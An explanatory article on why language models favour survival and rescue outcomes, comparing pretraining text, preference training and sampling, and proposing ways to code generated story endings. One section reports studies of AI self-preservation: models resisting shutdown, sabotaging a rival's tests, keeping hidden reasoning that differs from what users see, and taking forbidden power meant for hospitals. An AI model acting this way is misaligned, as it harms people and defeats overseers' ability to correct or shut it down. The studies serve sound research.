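# Why language models favour survival and rescue: alignment training or the text they learned from

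## What it means for a model to favour survival

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model asked for a disaster story may well let the characters live, and if asked to pick between two outcomes, it may well pick the one that saves people. A model has a survival tendency if it produces survival or rescue more often than a stated baseline, such as human writers given the same task. The tendency could come from the human text the model learned to write from, the later training that made it an assistant, or the way the question was asked.

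Here are two invented endings for the prompt "An asteroid will strike the Earth in nine days. Continue the story." In the first, a retired engineer named Ines finds the fault in the interceptor's guidance on the eighth night. The asteroid passes over the Pacific, and she walks home through a street full of people looking up. In the second, Ines finds the same fault an hour too late. She makes tea and rings her sister, and the story stops mid-sentence.

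Either ending would be an acceptable answer, but one ending alone is weak evidence about the model that wrote it. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and then draws one, partly by chance (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). The same prompt can therefore produce the rescue on one run and the tea on the next. Saying that a model favours survival is a claim about how often it writes survival endings over many runs.

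### How a base model becomes an assistant

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next in the text, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty of −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when the model gave the correct token a probability of 50% and about 4.6 when it gave 1%. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data.

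The result is a base model, which continues text and does not follow instructions. It may continue the asteroid prompt with a story, or with four more creative-writing exercises, since a web page that opens with one exercise often lists others after it.

Post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, using the same penalty as pretraining. According to Barolo, InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, learned from roughly 13,000 such examples by human writers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) counts 939,344 prompts in the SFT set for Olmo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

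SFT teaches a model how to answer, and preference optimisation then teaches it which of two passable answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings as a score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how far each update can move the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. If raters preferred the answer in which Ines is rescued to the one in which she has a cup of tea, the model would learn that preference at this stage.

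Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics and code, where a fixed rule determines whether an answer earns a reward. No rule can mark the ending of an asteroid story right or wrong, but this training may still change how a model pursues a goal, which matters when the model's own survival is at issue.

### Four outputs in which survival can win

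Researchers have looked for the tendency in four kinds of output. The asteroid can stand in for all of them (the wordings are invented):

| Output | The question | An answer that favours survival |
|---|---|---|
| Story ending | "Continue the story." | The rock misses, or people live through the strike |
| Choice between outcomes | "Which do you prefer: the asteroid misses, or you receive $1 million?" | The asteroid misses |
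| Action in a simulation | "You command the only interceptor. What do you do this turn?" | Launch it at the rock |
| Forecast | "How likely is it that humanity survives?" | A high probability |

A model can favour survival in one row of the table and not in another. Its choices and its story endings are the most likely to differ. A model that always chooses survival may still write an ending in which everyone dies when the user has asked for a tragedy. That is consistent, because an ending has to suit the story.

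The most developed method for measuring what a model favours is to have it choose between outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) used 50 outcomes, including mass extinction, nuclear war, one death averted in each of seven world regions, and the shutdown of the model itself. The study had five models choose between every possible pair, ten times in each order, in five settings: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The resulting 122,500 votes per model were used to fit a utility score for each outcome. The broad order hardly changed between settings. World events, which include nuclear war and mass extinction, shifted by 1.4 places on average, compared with 2.9 for outcomes about individual human lives. The models' ranking of catastrophes is therefore the steadier measurement, while their ranking of one life against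 another depends a good deal on what they are supposedly writing.

The same model can respond differently to a request for action depending on how the request is framed. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the same decision was a move in an academic game between two invented nations, all nine models engaged with it. A model could engage without choosing to launch, and a refusal doesn't show that it favours survival. But a researcher who asked only the direct question would have missed that the models' caution depended on the framing.

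Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises, with options ranging from surrender to all-out launch. Over 329 turns, no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal; at most they reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games even as its position got worse, and it lost all of them. It escalated sharply in games with a deadline and won 75% of them. Someone who saw only the open-ended games would have concluded that the model avoids catastrophe. The setting explains some of this behaviour, because the instructions cast each model as the leader of a threatened superpower, and the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen move with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

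Forecasting an outcome is also different from preferring it. A model can rank extinction as its least preferred outcome and still give it a 10% probability. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports roughly that figure from 241 models, and cautions that such outputs are not beliefs.

### Whose survival

Suppose the protagonist of a story, Ines, dies flying the interceptor that destroys an asteroid and saves humanity. A researcher who tracks whether the protagonist survives would record a death, while one who tracks whether humanity survives would record a rescue. If Ines instead survived in a bunker while everyone else died, the first researcher would record a rescue and the second a death. A researcher could also track a group, such as a crew, a town or a country, but one group may survive at another's expense. For example, in the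 game from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, only one nation has nuclear weapons, and it wins if it launches them and destroys the other nation.

The model's own survival is a separate matter, and researchers have run more experiments on it than on any of these. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 cases in which an AI system faces shutdown or replacement and can save itself only by harming society. In one, a system that allocates medical resources can secretly alter the test results of a more efficient rival. The researchers told each of 20 models to give a "superficial" thought visible to users and an "inner" thought hidden from them. GPT-5-Chat took the safe option in 99.1% of its superficial thoughts and the self-preserving one in 92.7% of its inner thoughts. Claude Opus 4.1 took the self-preserving option in 2.9% of its inner thoughts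 and refused about a third of the cases. Because the prompt demanded a hidden thought at odds with a public one, the models may have been playing a part in their inner answers.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed four copies of a model in a simulation where they could draw power from a shared battery or from a grid. The goal of surviving for 13 turns came from the prompt, which also warned that the grid supplied hospitals and homes. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid. Other models drew from it up to 36 times in one simulation, even when they had started with enough power to last all 13 turns.

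Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no such goal. They put two agents side by side with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3%. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. The attack and sharing rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so they are rough estimates. The models are also old by now.

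None of this is evidence that a model prefers human survival. In the cases that Lu and colleagues built, the model can save itself only by harming society, so a high rate of self-preservation counts, if anything, against a concern for human life. In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, the copies that tapped the grid harmed people unnecessarily, because where power was scarce, equal shares of the battery would have kept all four copies running. A low rate of tapping the grid is also hard to interpret. The prompt called the grid forbidden and its use a major ethical violation, so a model that left it alone may only have been obeying. Trhlik and colleagues put AI and human survival on one list and found that their order changed with how the question was presented. For six of the seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when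 the task was a school essay, but it did so for none of them when the question stood alone.

The causes may differ as well. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that researchers at Palisade, a group that has run such tests, suggest resistance to shutdown comes partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. In that training, most of the reward depends on the final answer, which a program cannot reach if someone switches it off. This would explain the resistance to shutdown but not the fate of Ines. The article also finds that the published experiments do not demonstrate a survival drive like an animal's.

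### More often than what?

Whether a model favours survival depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity survives the asteroid in 80 out of 100 stories by an assistant, 60 out of 100 by its base model, and 85 out of 100 by human writers. The assistant favours survival compared with an even split or its base model, but slightly disfavours it compared with human writers. Only the 20-point gap between the assistant and its base model shows the effect of post-training, which in this example made the model more like the human writers.

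An even split is a useful baseline for a forced choice between two options, where a model with no preference should pick each about half the time. It is a poor baseline for stories, because nothing suggests that half of all asteroid stories should end in extinction. A better comparison for those is what human writers produce from the same prompt. Comparing a model with its base model isolates the effect of post-training, but developers do not always release the base model. Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, has no released base model. Real frequencies can serve as a baseline for events with records, such as shipwrecks or heart operations, but not for human extinction.

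Whether a model favours survival depends on what its estimate is compared with, as Kauk's forecasts show. Kauk asked models how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, a question that 1,321 AI researchers had already answered. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of them lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Compared with an even split, that strongly favours survival. However, the researchers' median was 5%, so the typical model was more pessimistic than the typical researcher. The models look more optimistic if means are compared, because theirs was 10.2% while a minority of very high estimates raised the researchers' to 16.2%. Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models judged independently, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

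Any comparison has to use the same wording on both sides. Of the five settings that Trhlik and colleagues tried, a bare question produced the second most divergent rankings, after the Reddit post, so it can't be treated as a neutral baseline.

### Why "text or alignment training" is not a clean either-or

The stages of training overlap, so we can't attribute everything in a base model to human writing, or everything the assistant adds to its developer's values. SFT also trains on text, with the same penalty as pretraining, and some of that text comes from other models. Base models can also learn from assistant-like text before post-training begins. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released with their full data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage then added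 100 billion more, in which the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. If the resulting base model rescued Ines unusually often, some of that tendency might come from this material rather than from novels.

Any comparison of a model "before" and "after" training has to name the two checkpoints, because the order of stages can mislead. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains that the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, without visible reasoning, first goes through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces and only then through its own instruction training.

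Post-training also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the odds of answers that the model sometimes produces, so it can make rescue endings more common only if the model already writes some. To study this dependence, Ettinger and colleagues trained a variant, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO first.

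Some researchers have credited pretraining without comparing a base model with the assistant built on it. Masumori and Ikegami attribute their agents' behaviour to large-scale pretraining. Trhlik and colleagues argue that the effect of setting must come from pretraining because it appears in models from three countries and in two kinds of architecture. But developers in different countries use much the same post-training methods, which would explain the resemblance equally well. Data can show only how much the rate of one output, for one kind of survival, changes between two checkpoints, and which training examples changed it.

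## How text, reward and sampling could each produce the tendency

A model might write that Ines stops the asteroid because most human stories of that kind end in rescue, because raters preferred rescues during post-training, or because the program that selects the model's words favours the most likely wording. All three causes can affect the same answer. Working through each with invented percentages shows what evidence could distinguish them.

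### Inheritance from human text

Suppose that 60% of the human stories that begin like the asteroid prompt end in survival and 40% end in death. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual ending, so a model that gives survival a probability of *p* has an average penalty of −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*). This is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.98 at *p* = 0.9, and it is lowest, at 0.67, when *p* = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of survival towards the frequency in the text, rather than pushing the model to always write the more common ending. If a program draws each token with the probability the model gives it, about 60 stories in 100 should end in survival.

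The same logic applies to errors. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. They give this as a reason for training a model further.

A model's predictions depend on how often people survive in texts that resemble the prompt, which may differ a good deal from how often they survive in the training text as a whole. People threatened by an asteroid survive at different rates in disaster novels and in news reports, and novels may contain many survivors because the story needs characters who live to the end.

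Some of the frequencies in pretraining text remain in a model after post-training, even when its ordinary answers don't reflect them. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted how often each US state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name states and give a probability for each, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to the states' relative frequencies in RedPajama. When they asked models only to name a state, the answers were repeatedly California and Texas. RedPajama is only a proxy for Claude's training text, and the result may not extend to story endings, because a state's name is only a word or two, while an ending follows hundreds of words.

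The prediction is weaker for long stories. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave base models a prompt from Reddit's creative-writing forum and the first 128 tokens of a human story, then let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. Human text stays about equally predictable from beginning to end, but the models' text became increasingly random, so the drift is worst at a story's ending. Larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones. At the rate the researchers' theory predicts for stories, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. Cao and colleagues did not count how many characters survived, so the drift could make survival more or less common, and a small gap in survival rates between a base model and human writers may only reflect accumulated error.

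SFT also works by imitation. If 90% of the stories among its example answers end well, the model will move towards 90%, even though no rater has compared a happy ending with a sad one. The tendency then comes from a second, much smaller body of text, which the developer chose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can also make outputs more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

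### Reward for survival

Preference optimisation changes the frequencies that a model starts with. RLHF trains the model to earn a high average reward, less a penalty that grows as the model departs from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible solution to that trade-off:

> p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, and y is one complete answer to it.
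- p(y | x) is the probability of that answer after training, if training reaches its target.
- p_ref(y | x) is the probability of the same answer in the starting model, or reference model. This is usually the SFT model and not the base model.
- r(x, y) is the reward, the score that the reward model gives the answer.
- β (beta) is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.
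- exp means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.
- Z(x) is the sum of p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p / p_ref) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Since Z(x) does not depend on the new model, the objective can be rearranged into another KL divergence, between the new model and the right-hand side of the formula. That divergence is smallest when the two match. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.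 DPO has the same target, so the formula applies to both methods.

Comparing two answers makes the formula easier to use, because Z(x) cancels out. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to explain why training reduces variety. For the asteroid story, with odds meaning the probability of survival divided by the probability of death, it becomes:

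> odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward advantage / β)

Suppose the reward model scores every survival ending 1 point above every death ending. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of linking rewards to human choices, a 1-point gap means raters pick survival in about 73% of pairs. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of survival by *e*², or about 7.4.

| Survival rate before | Odds before | Odds after | Survival rate after |
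|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 11.1 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 7% |

The same raters and the same penalty produce one assistant that nearly always rescues humanity and another that usually doesn't, because the starting models differ. Learning from text alone gives the first model a survival rate of 60%, and the reward raises it to 92%, so both stages contribute to the result.

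Percentage points can also mislead researchers who compare models. The reward in the example multiplies the odds by 7.4 whether a model starts at a rate of 10% or 90%, but it adds 35 points in the first case and less than 9 in the second, where the effect would look weak. Researchers comparing checkpoints should therefore report odds as well as rates.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the size of the reward. If β is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same 1-point advantage multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a starting rate of 10% to above 99.9%. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the best policy is to produce only the highest-scoring text, so even a tiny advantage for survival would remove every death ending.

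In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), West and Potts found a similar pattern in a much simpler task. They asked versions of the open model Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were fairly even, though 7 was already the most common. The post-trained versions' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread, and one version answered 7 most of the time. The version trained with SFT alone changed least. The preference for 7, which people share, seems to begin in pretraining and grow in post-training. The choice of number has no moral stakes, so a preference can grow this way without reflecting any value.

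Real training may not reach the formula's target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, a model that cannot represent the target exactly may end up producing only a handful of outputs. Variety can also shrink when rewards are equal. Under the formula, two endings with the same reward keep their original odds, but *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning on checkable tasks without a penalty and concludes that the correct answer that was most common at the start eventually takes all the probability. In the asteroid example, a developer who rewarded stories only for keeping to a word limit could therefore raise survival from 60% to nearly 100%. The analysis treats each kind of answer as separate, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so it shows that such a shift is possible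 but not how large it is likely to be.

### Valuing life or preferring pleasant text

The 1-point advantage in the example could have more than one source. Raters may have chosen the rescue because they thought the model should care about human lives, or because they found it more cheerful, more familiar or less likely to upset someone. Any of these reasons would raise the survival rate during post-training, but only concern for human life is alignment in the sense developers intend.

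Suppose a model offers raters two other endings. In one, humanity survives the asteroid in crowded bunkers, hungry and quarrelling. In the other, everyone dies, but Ines and her neighbours spend their last evening singing on a hillside, and the prose is lovely. The bunker ending scores higher if the reward is for valuing life, and the hillside ending scores higher if the reward is for pleasant text. If the reward is for familiar text, the higher score goes to whichever ending resembles more of what people have already written.

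Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence that raters reward familiarity. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, in which both answers had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The researchers describe the reward as the answer's true value plus α · log p_ref(y | x), where α (alpha) measures how strongly raters favour familiar text. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. The more probable answers may also have been clearer, since matching on correctness does not rule out other differences. Still, the finding means that survival endings could earn a higher reward merely because they are common.

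Replacing human raters with models may not solve the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which model judges favoured text they found easy to predict, whoever had written it. According to the paper's full title, post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text as a judge. This is a reason not to infer a model's judgements from its writing, or the reverse.

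The evidence for pleasantness is weaker. In a small contest that West and Potts ran, human judges found the base models' poems the most original, while the post-trained models' poems seemed more pleasant but less original. But *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models consistently favoured emotionally positive options, while others favoured negative or neutral ones. Pleasantness may therefore explain the endings that one developer's model writes but not another's.

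Korbak and colleagues note that a developer's guidelines and choice of raters shape what a reward model learns. A story in which eight billion people die may lose points for its subject alone, either because raters dislike disturbing material or because the guidelines tell them to mark it down.

A model that values life can still write a tragedy on request, but one that has learned to be pleasant may soften it. In the extreme case, a model ended every story with a wedding. The difference also matters outside fiction, because a model that has learned to be pleasant may soften a warning that somebody needs to hear.

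### Sampling and the likeliest wording

Temperature is a setting that changes how a program picks tokens (words or pieces of words) from a trained model's predictions. As *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) defines it, the program raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/τ, where τ (tau) is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0, the program always picks the most likely one. People often lower the temperature to keep text coherent.

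This can change who survives, because several wordings can describe the same outcome. Suppose that a model can end the asteroid story in only seven ways. Humanity survives in one wording, which has a probability of 40%, and dies in the other six, which have a probability of 10% each. Without adjustment, the model would produce an ending in which humanity dies 60% of the time. But a program that always chose the most likely complete wording would produce the survival ending every time.

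At a temperature of 0.5, applied to whole wordings, the program squares each probability and then divides by the total. The survival wording goes from 0.4 to 0.16, and the six death wordings go from 0.1 to 0.01 each, or 0.06 together. Survival therefore rises from 40% to 0.16 / 0.22, or about 73%, although neither the text nor a reward favoured it.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying problem in multiple-choice questions. "Computer" and "PC" can be the same answer, but the model splits that answer's probability between the two words. An answer with only one name may therefore score higher than one that is more likely overall.

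In practice, programs apply temperature to one token at a time, which can reverse the result. Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this is not equivalent to applying it to whole texts, and gave a small example in which the two methods favour opposite choices. In the asteroid story, suppose the first word already settles whether humanity lives. The program then gives survival a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and death a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so the chance of survival falls to about 31%. If all seven wordings begin with different words, it returns to 73%. Real stories branch at many points, so the temperature alone doesn't determine which outcome it will favour. Low temperature could also favour death if death had a stock wording, such as a hero's last message home, while the survival endings varied widely.

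Researchers can test whether low temperature causes the tendency by sampling at several temperatures. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that temperatures from 0.5 to 5 could only sharpen or flatten preferences that a model already had. If a model favours survival at a temperature of 1, low temperature is not the cause. The test is less revealing in assistants because their outputs hardly change with temperature, according to *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the loss of variety after post-training.

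Training may have built something like a low temperature into the models. When Zhang and colleagues added their familiarity term to the reward formula, the result raised the starting model's probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, γ is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 on whole wordings. The seven-wording model would then choose survival 73% of the time even at a temperature of 1, and even if raters had no preference about who lived. The measured values of α can't go directly into this calculation, because the researchers estimated them from average likelihood per token and on HelpSteer's own rating scale.

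Post-training must do more than sharpen probabilities in this way. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that, on questions that called for a number, the most likely token had on average 66% of the probability in chat models and 28% in base models. The base and chat models had the same most likely token in only 48% of cases. Sharpening alone would have left that token unchanged.

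### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about where a survival tendency should appear and what should remove it. The table lists the predictions of each explanation, assuming the others play no part.

| Test | Inheritance from text | Reward for valuing life | Reward for pleasant or familiar text | Low-temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's rate, at temperature 1 | Close to the rate in similar human texts | Could be high or low | Could be high or low, but familiarity needs survival to have the likeliest wordings already | Shows no effect until the temperature falls |
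| Each training stage | Appears in pretraining; SFT moves it towards the rate in the example answers | Rises in preference optimisation | Rises in preference optimisation, and familiarity makes endings more alike | No change if every checkpoint runs at temperature 1 |
| Fewer survival stories in pretraining | Falls in the base model and the assistant | Falls in the assistant, which starts from lower odds | Falls in the assistant, most of all if familiarity is the cause | Falls if survival loses its dominant wording |
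| Different preference data | No change | Falls if raters stop choosing answers because people live | Falls if the two answers in each pair match in tone and familiarity | No change |
| Different question format | Changes with the genre | Strongest in choices and actions | Strongest in stories, weak between plainly worded options | Depends on how many wordings each outcome has |

Removing survival stories from the pretraining text should lower the assistant's rate under every explanation that involves training, so a drop would show that the text matters but wouldn't rule out an effect of the reward. In the worked example, cutting the starting rate from 60% to 10% lowers the assistant's rate from 92% to 45% with the same reward.

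The two kinds of reward overlap at the preference stage, so a rise in survival endings between the SFT and DPO checkpoints cannot show whether the model learned to value life. The variety of those endings offers a clue. If the reward treats all survival endings alike, the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged, so they should stay as varied as before. A reward for familiarity makes them converge on a few stock rescues. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. That fits a reward for familiarity better, but a weak penalty could reduce variety under either reward. Changing the preference pairs is a stronger test, especially with pairs like the bunkers and the hillside.

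The effects of rewarding familiar text and of sampling at a low temperature are hard to distinguish in an assistant, because both concentrate probability on wordings that were already likely. Comparing the assistant with the checkpoint it was trained from can separate them. If survival becomes more common in the checkpoint's outputs only when the temperature is lowered, but the assistant favours it at a temperature of 1, preference optimisation has changed the model's own probabilities.

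Asking a model to answer A for survival or B for death can remove the effect of multiple wordings, because each outcome then has only one. In this format, a temperature of 0.5 raises a 60% probability to 69% and lowers a 40% probability to 31%, exaggerating whichever outcome was already more likely. But the letters introduce another bias. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that most models preferred option C even when all four options were empty, and the order of the options can matter too. A survival tendency that follows a letter or a position is an artefact of how the question was asked, so it supports none of the explanations in the table.

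The clearest design would change the text and the reward separately. A researcher would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text with fewer survival stories, then give each model preference training with and without a reward for survival. If the worked example were right, the reward would raise the survival rate from 60% to 92% in the model trained on ordinary text, and from 10% to 45% in the other. It would multiply the odds by 7.4 in both models, and the effect of the text would be visible before preference training began. Pretraining two models costs much more than comparing checkpoints that developers have already released.

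## Measuring who survives in generated stories

The natural measure for comparing training stages is the share of generated stories in which people survive. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured this. Researchers have measured how cheerful, tidy and predictable model-written fiction is, and some have classified its endings as positive or negative. The techniques they used could also record who is alive at the end.

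### Coding an ending

A suitable prompt describes a threat without settling the outcome. "An asteroid will strike the Earth in nine days" is slightly flawed, because "will" suggests that the asteroid does hit. "Astronomers find an asteroid on course for the Earth" leaves the ending open. A full set would need at least a hundred such prompts, covering plagues, floods and wars as well as asteroids.

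The instructions around the prompt should be neutral too. In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) had six models plan a story by choosing 20 elements from a list of 200. GPT-5 chose very different elements when told it was a hopeful writer than when told it was a cynical one, though its choices were about equally varied. A researcher who asked for an uplifting story would mostly be measuring how well the model follows instructions.

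Each model then responds to every prompt at one fixed temperature. Jung and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and ran each combination of model and instruction 160 times. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the protagonists of 4,400 model stories with those of 200 human ones, and set the temperature of the open models to 0.7. A temperature of 1 is better for counting survivors, because lowering the temperature can itself change which characters survive.

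Another story from the same prompt adds less information than a story from a new prompt, because a model tends to repeat itself. When Jung and colleagues gave GPT-5 their basic instruction 160 times, it never chose 77 of the 200 story elements. Forty prompts with five stories each are therefore much better than two prompts with a hundred each.

Someone then has to read each story and record what happened to humanity. A workable set of codes might be:

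| Code | What happens | In the asteroid story |
|---|---|---|
| Averted threat | The danger never arrives | Ines repairs the interceptor and the rock misses |
| Rescue | The danger arrives, and somebody saves the people in its path | Ships evacuate the coast before the wave |
| Escape | People get themselves out of its way | Families walk inland and live |
| Partial survival | Many die and some live | A few thousand people emerge from bunkers |
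| Extinction | Nobody lives | The last radio goes quiet |
| Unresolved | The writer leaves the outcome open | Ines makes tea, and the story ends |

The protagonist's fate needs its own code, since Ines may die saving everyone else. The coder also needs a rule for what counts as alive. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024) reproduces a story by Gemini Pro in which sunspots consume the Earth and leave no trace of civilisation, but human consciousness lives on in space, "forever free and forever connected". A coder who counts only living human bodies would record this as an extinction.

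Reading thousands of stories is expensive, so researchers usually have a model do most of the labelling. They should hide each story's author from the model and check that it uses only the allowed labels. In *What Is Waiting for Us at the End?*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) asked models to label endings as positive, negative or neutral, and found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to produce labels outside these three.

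Human readers then code a sample of the same stories. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 80% of stories as survivals. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. The raw 90% overstates how reliable the coding is, because most stories have the same answer.

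Brei and colleagues had experts annotate 100 stories for eight features of the protagonist, such as complexity and whether the character's fate is settled, and reached a kappa of 0.56. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash answer questions about the plot and structure of 61,608 stories. It agreed with two human readers at an average kappa of 0.84, while the readers agreed with each other at 0.74. Whether anyone is alive should be easier to judge than whether a character is complex. But the *StoryScope* readers covered only 12 stories, and a sample that small might contain two or three extinctions, so a survival study should oversample stories that the annotating model has coded as deaths.

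The human stories used for comparison should answer the same prompts as the generated ones. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) is a natural starting point because it adds stories by GPT-3.5 to a collection of stories that people wrote in response to prompts on Reddit. Older collections are weaker for this purpose because models may have trained on them. Brei and colleagues used only human stories from the previous year and checked that a model was unlikely to have written them.

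Those researchers, like Russell and colleagues, had a model read each human story and write a prompt to fit it. Such prompts can reveal the ending. In one that Russell and colleagues print, a case forever changes a forensic scientist's view of the living and the dead, so she evidently survives it. Revealing endings in this way pulls the models' endings towards the human ones and makes a real difference look smaller.

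### Happy endings in earlier models

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of endings, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers collected 819 plot summaries of recent English-language films from Wikipedia, leaving out famous films that GPT-4 might have memorised. They gave GPT-4 each film's genre, with a reworded title and opening situation, and had it write its own plot summary. Sixteen trained annotators then sorted 440 of the summaries into seven story arcs, which trace the protagonist's fortunes from beginning to end. Three annotators labelled each summary, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.62.

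| Story arc | Human summaries | GPT-4 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Riches to Rags (a steady fall) | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus (fall, rise, fall) | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to Riches (a steady rise) | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The Riches to Rags and Oedipus arcs, both of which end in a fall, together accounted for 23.9% of the human summaries and 3.0% of GPT-4's. The most common arc in both sets was Man in a Hole, in which a character gets into trouble and out again, as in most rescue stories. GPT-4 used it in more than half of its summaries.

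Tian and colleagues suggest RLHF as "one possible explanation", but they didn't test it because they had no base model to compare with GPT-4. Their figures do count against the simple alternative that GPT-4 only exaggerated the frequencies in human films, as a low temperature applied to whole arcs would. In that case the Rags to Riches arc, already rare in films, should have become rarer, but its frequency tripled. Other explanations remain open, because GPT-4's training text contained much more than films, and a model can exaggerate common wordings as well as common arcs.

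GPT-4 could write unhappy endings when asked. When Tian and colleagues requested specific arcs, GPT-4 produced Oedipus in 64% of attempts and Icarus, a rise followed by a sharp fall, in 67%, close to its 71% for Man in a Hole. It produced Riches to Rags only 33% of the time, but did no better with Cinderella, another arc that ends happily. The shortage of unhappy endings therefore came largely from what GPT-4 wrote by default.

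A story's arc doesn't show whether anyone dies in it. A banker who loses his fortune and lives to be ninety has a falling arc, and a story with a happy arc can include a death. Nobody counted the deaths, but one annotator complained that the machine-written stories never put their characters at real risk, which suggests that few characters died.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues found a similar bias in stories for computer games, where GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all favoured positive endings. The bias was therefore not limited to GPT-4 or to film plots, although a positive ending in a game may mean only that the player finds the treasure.

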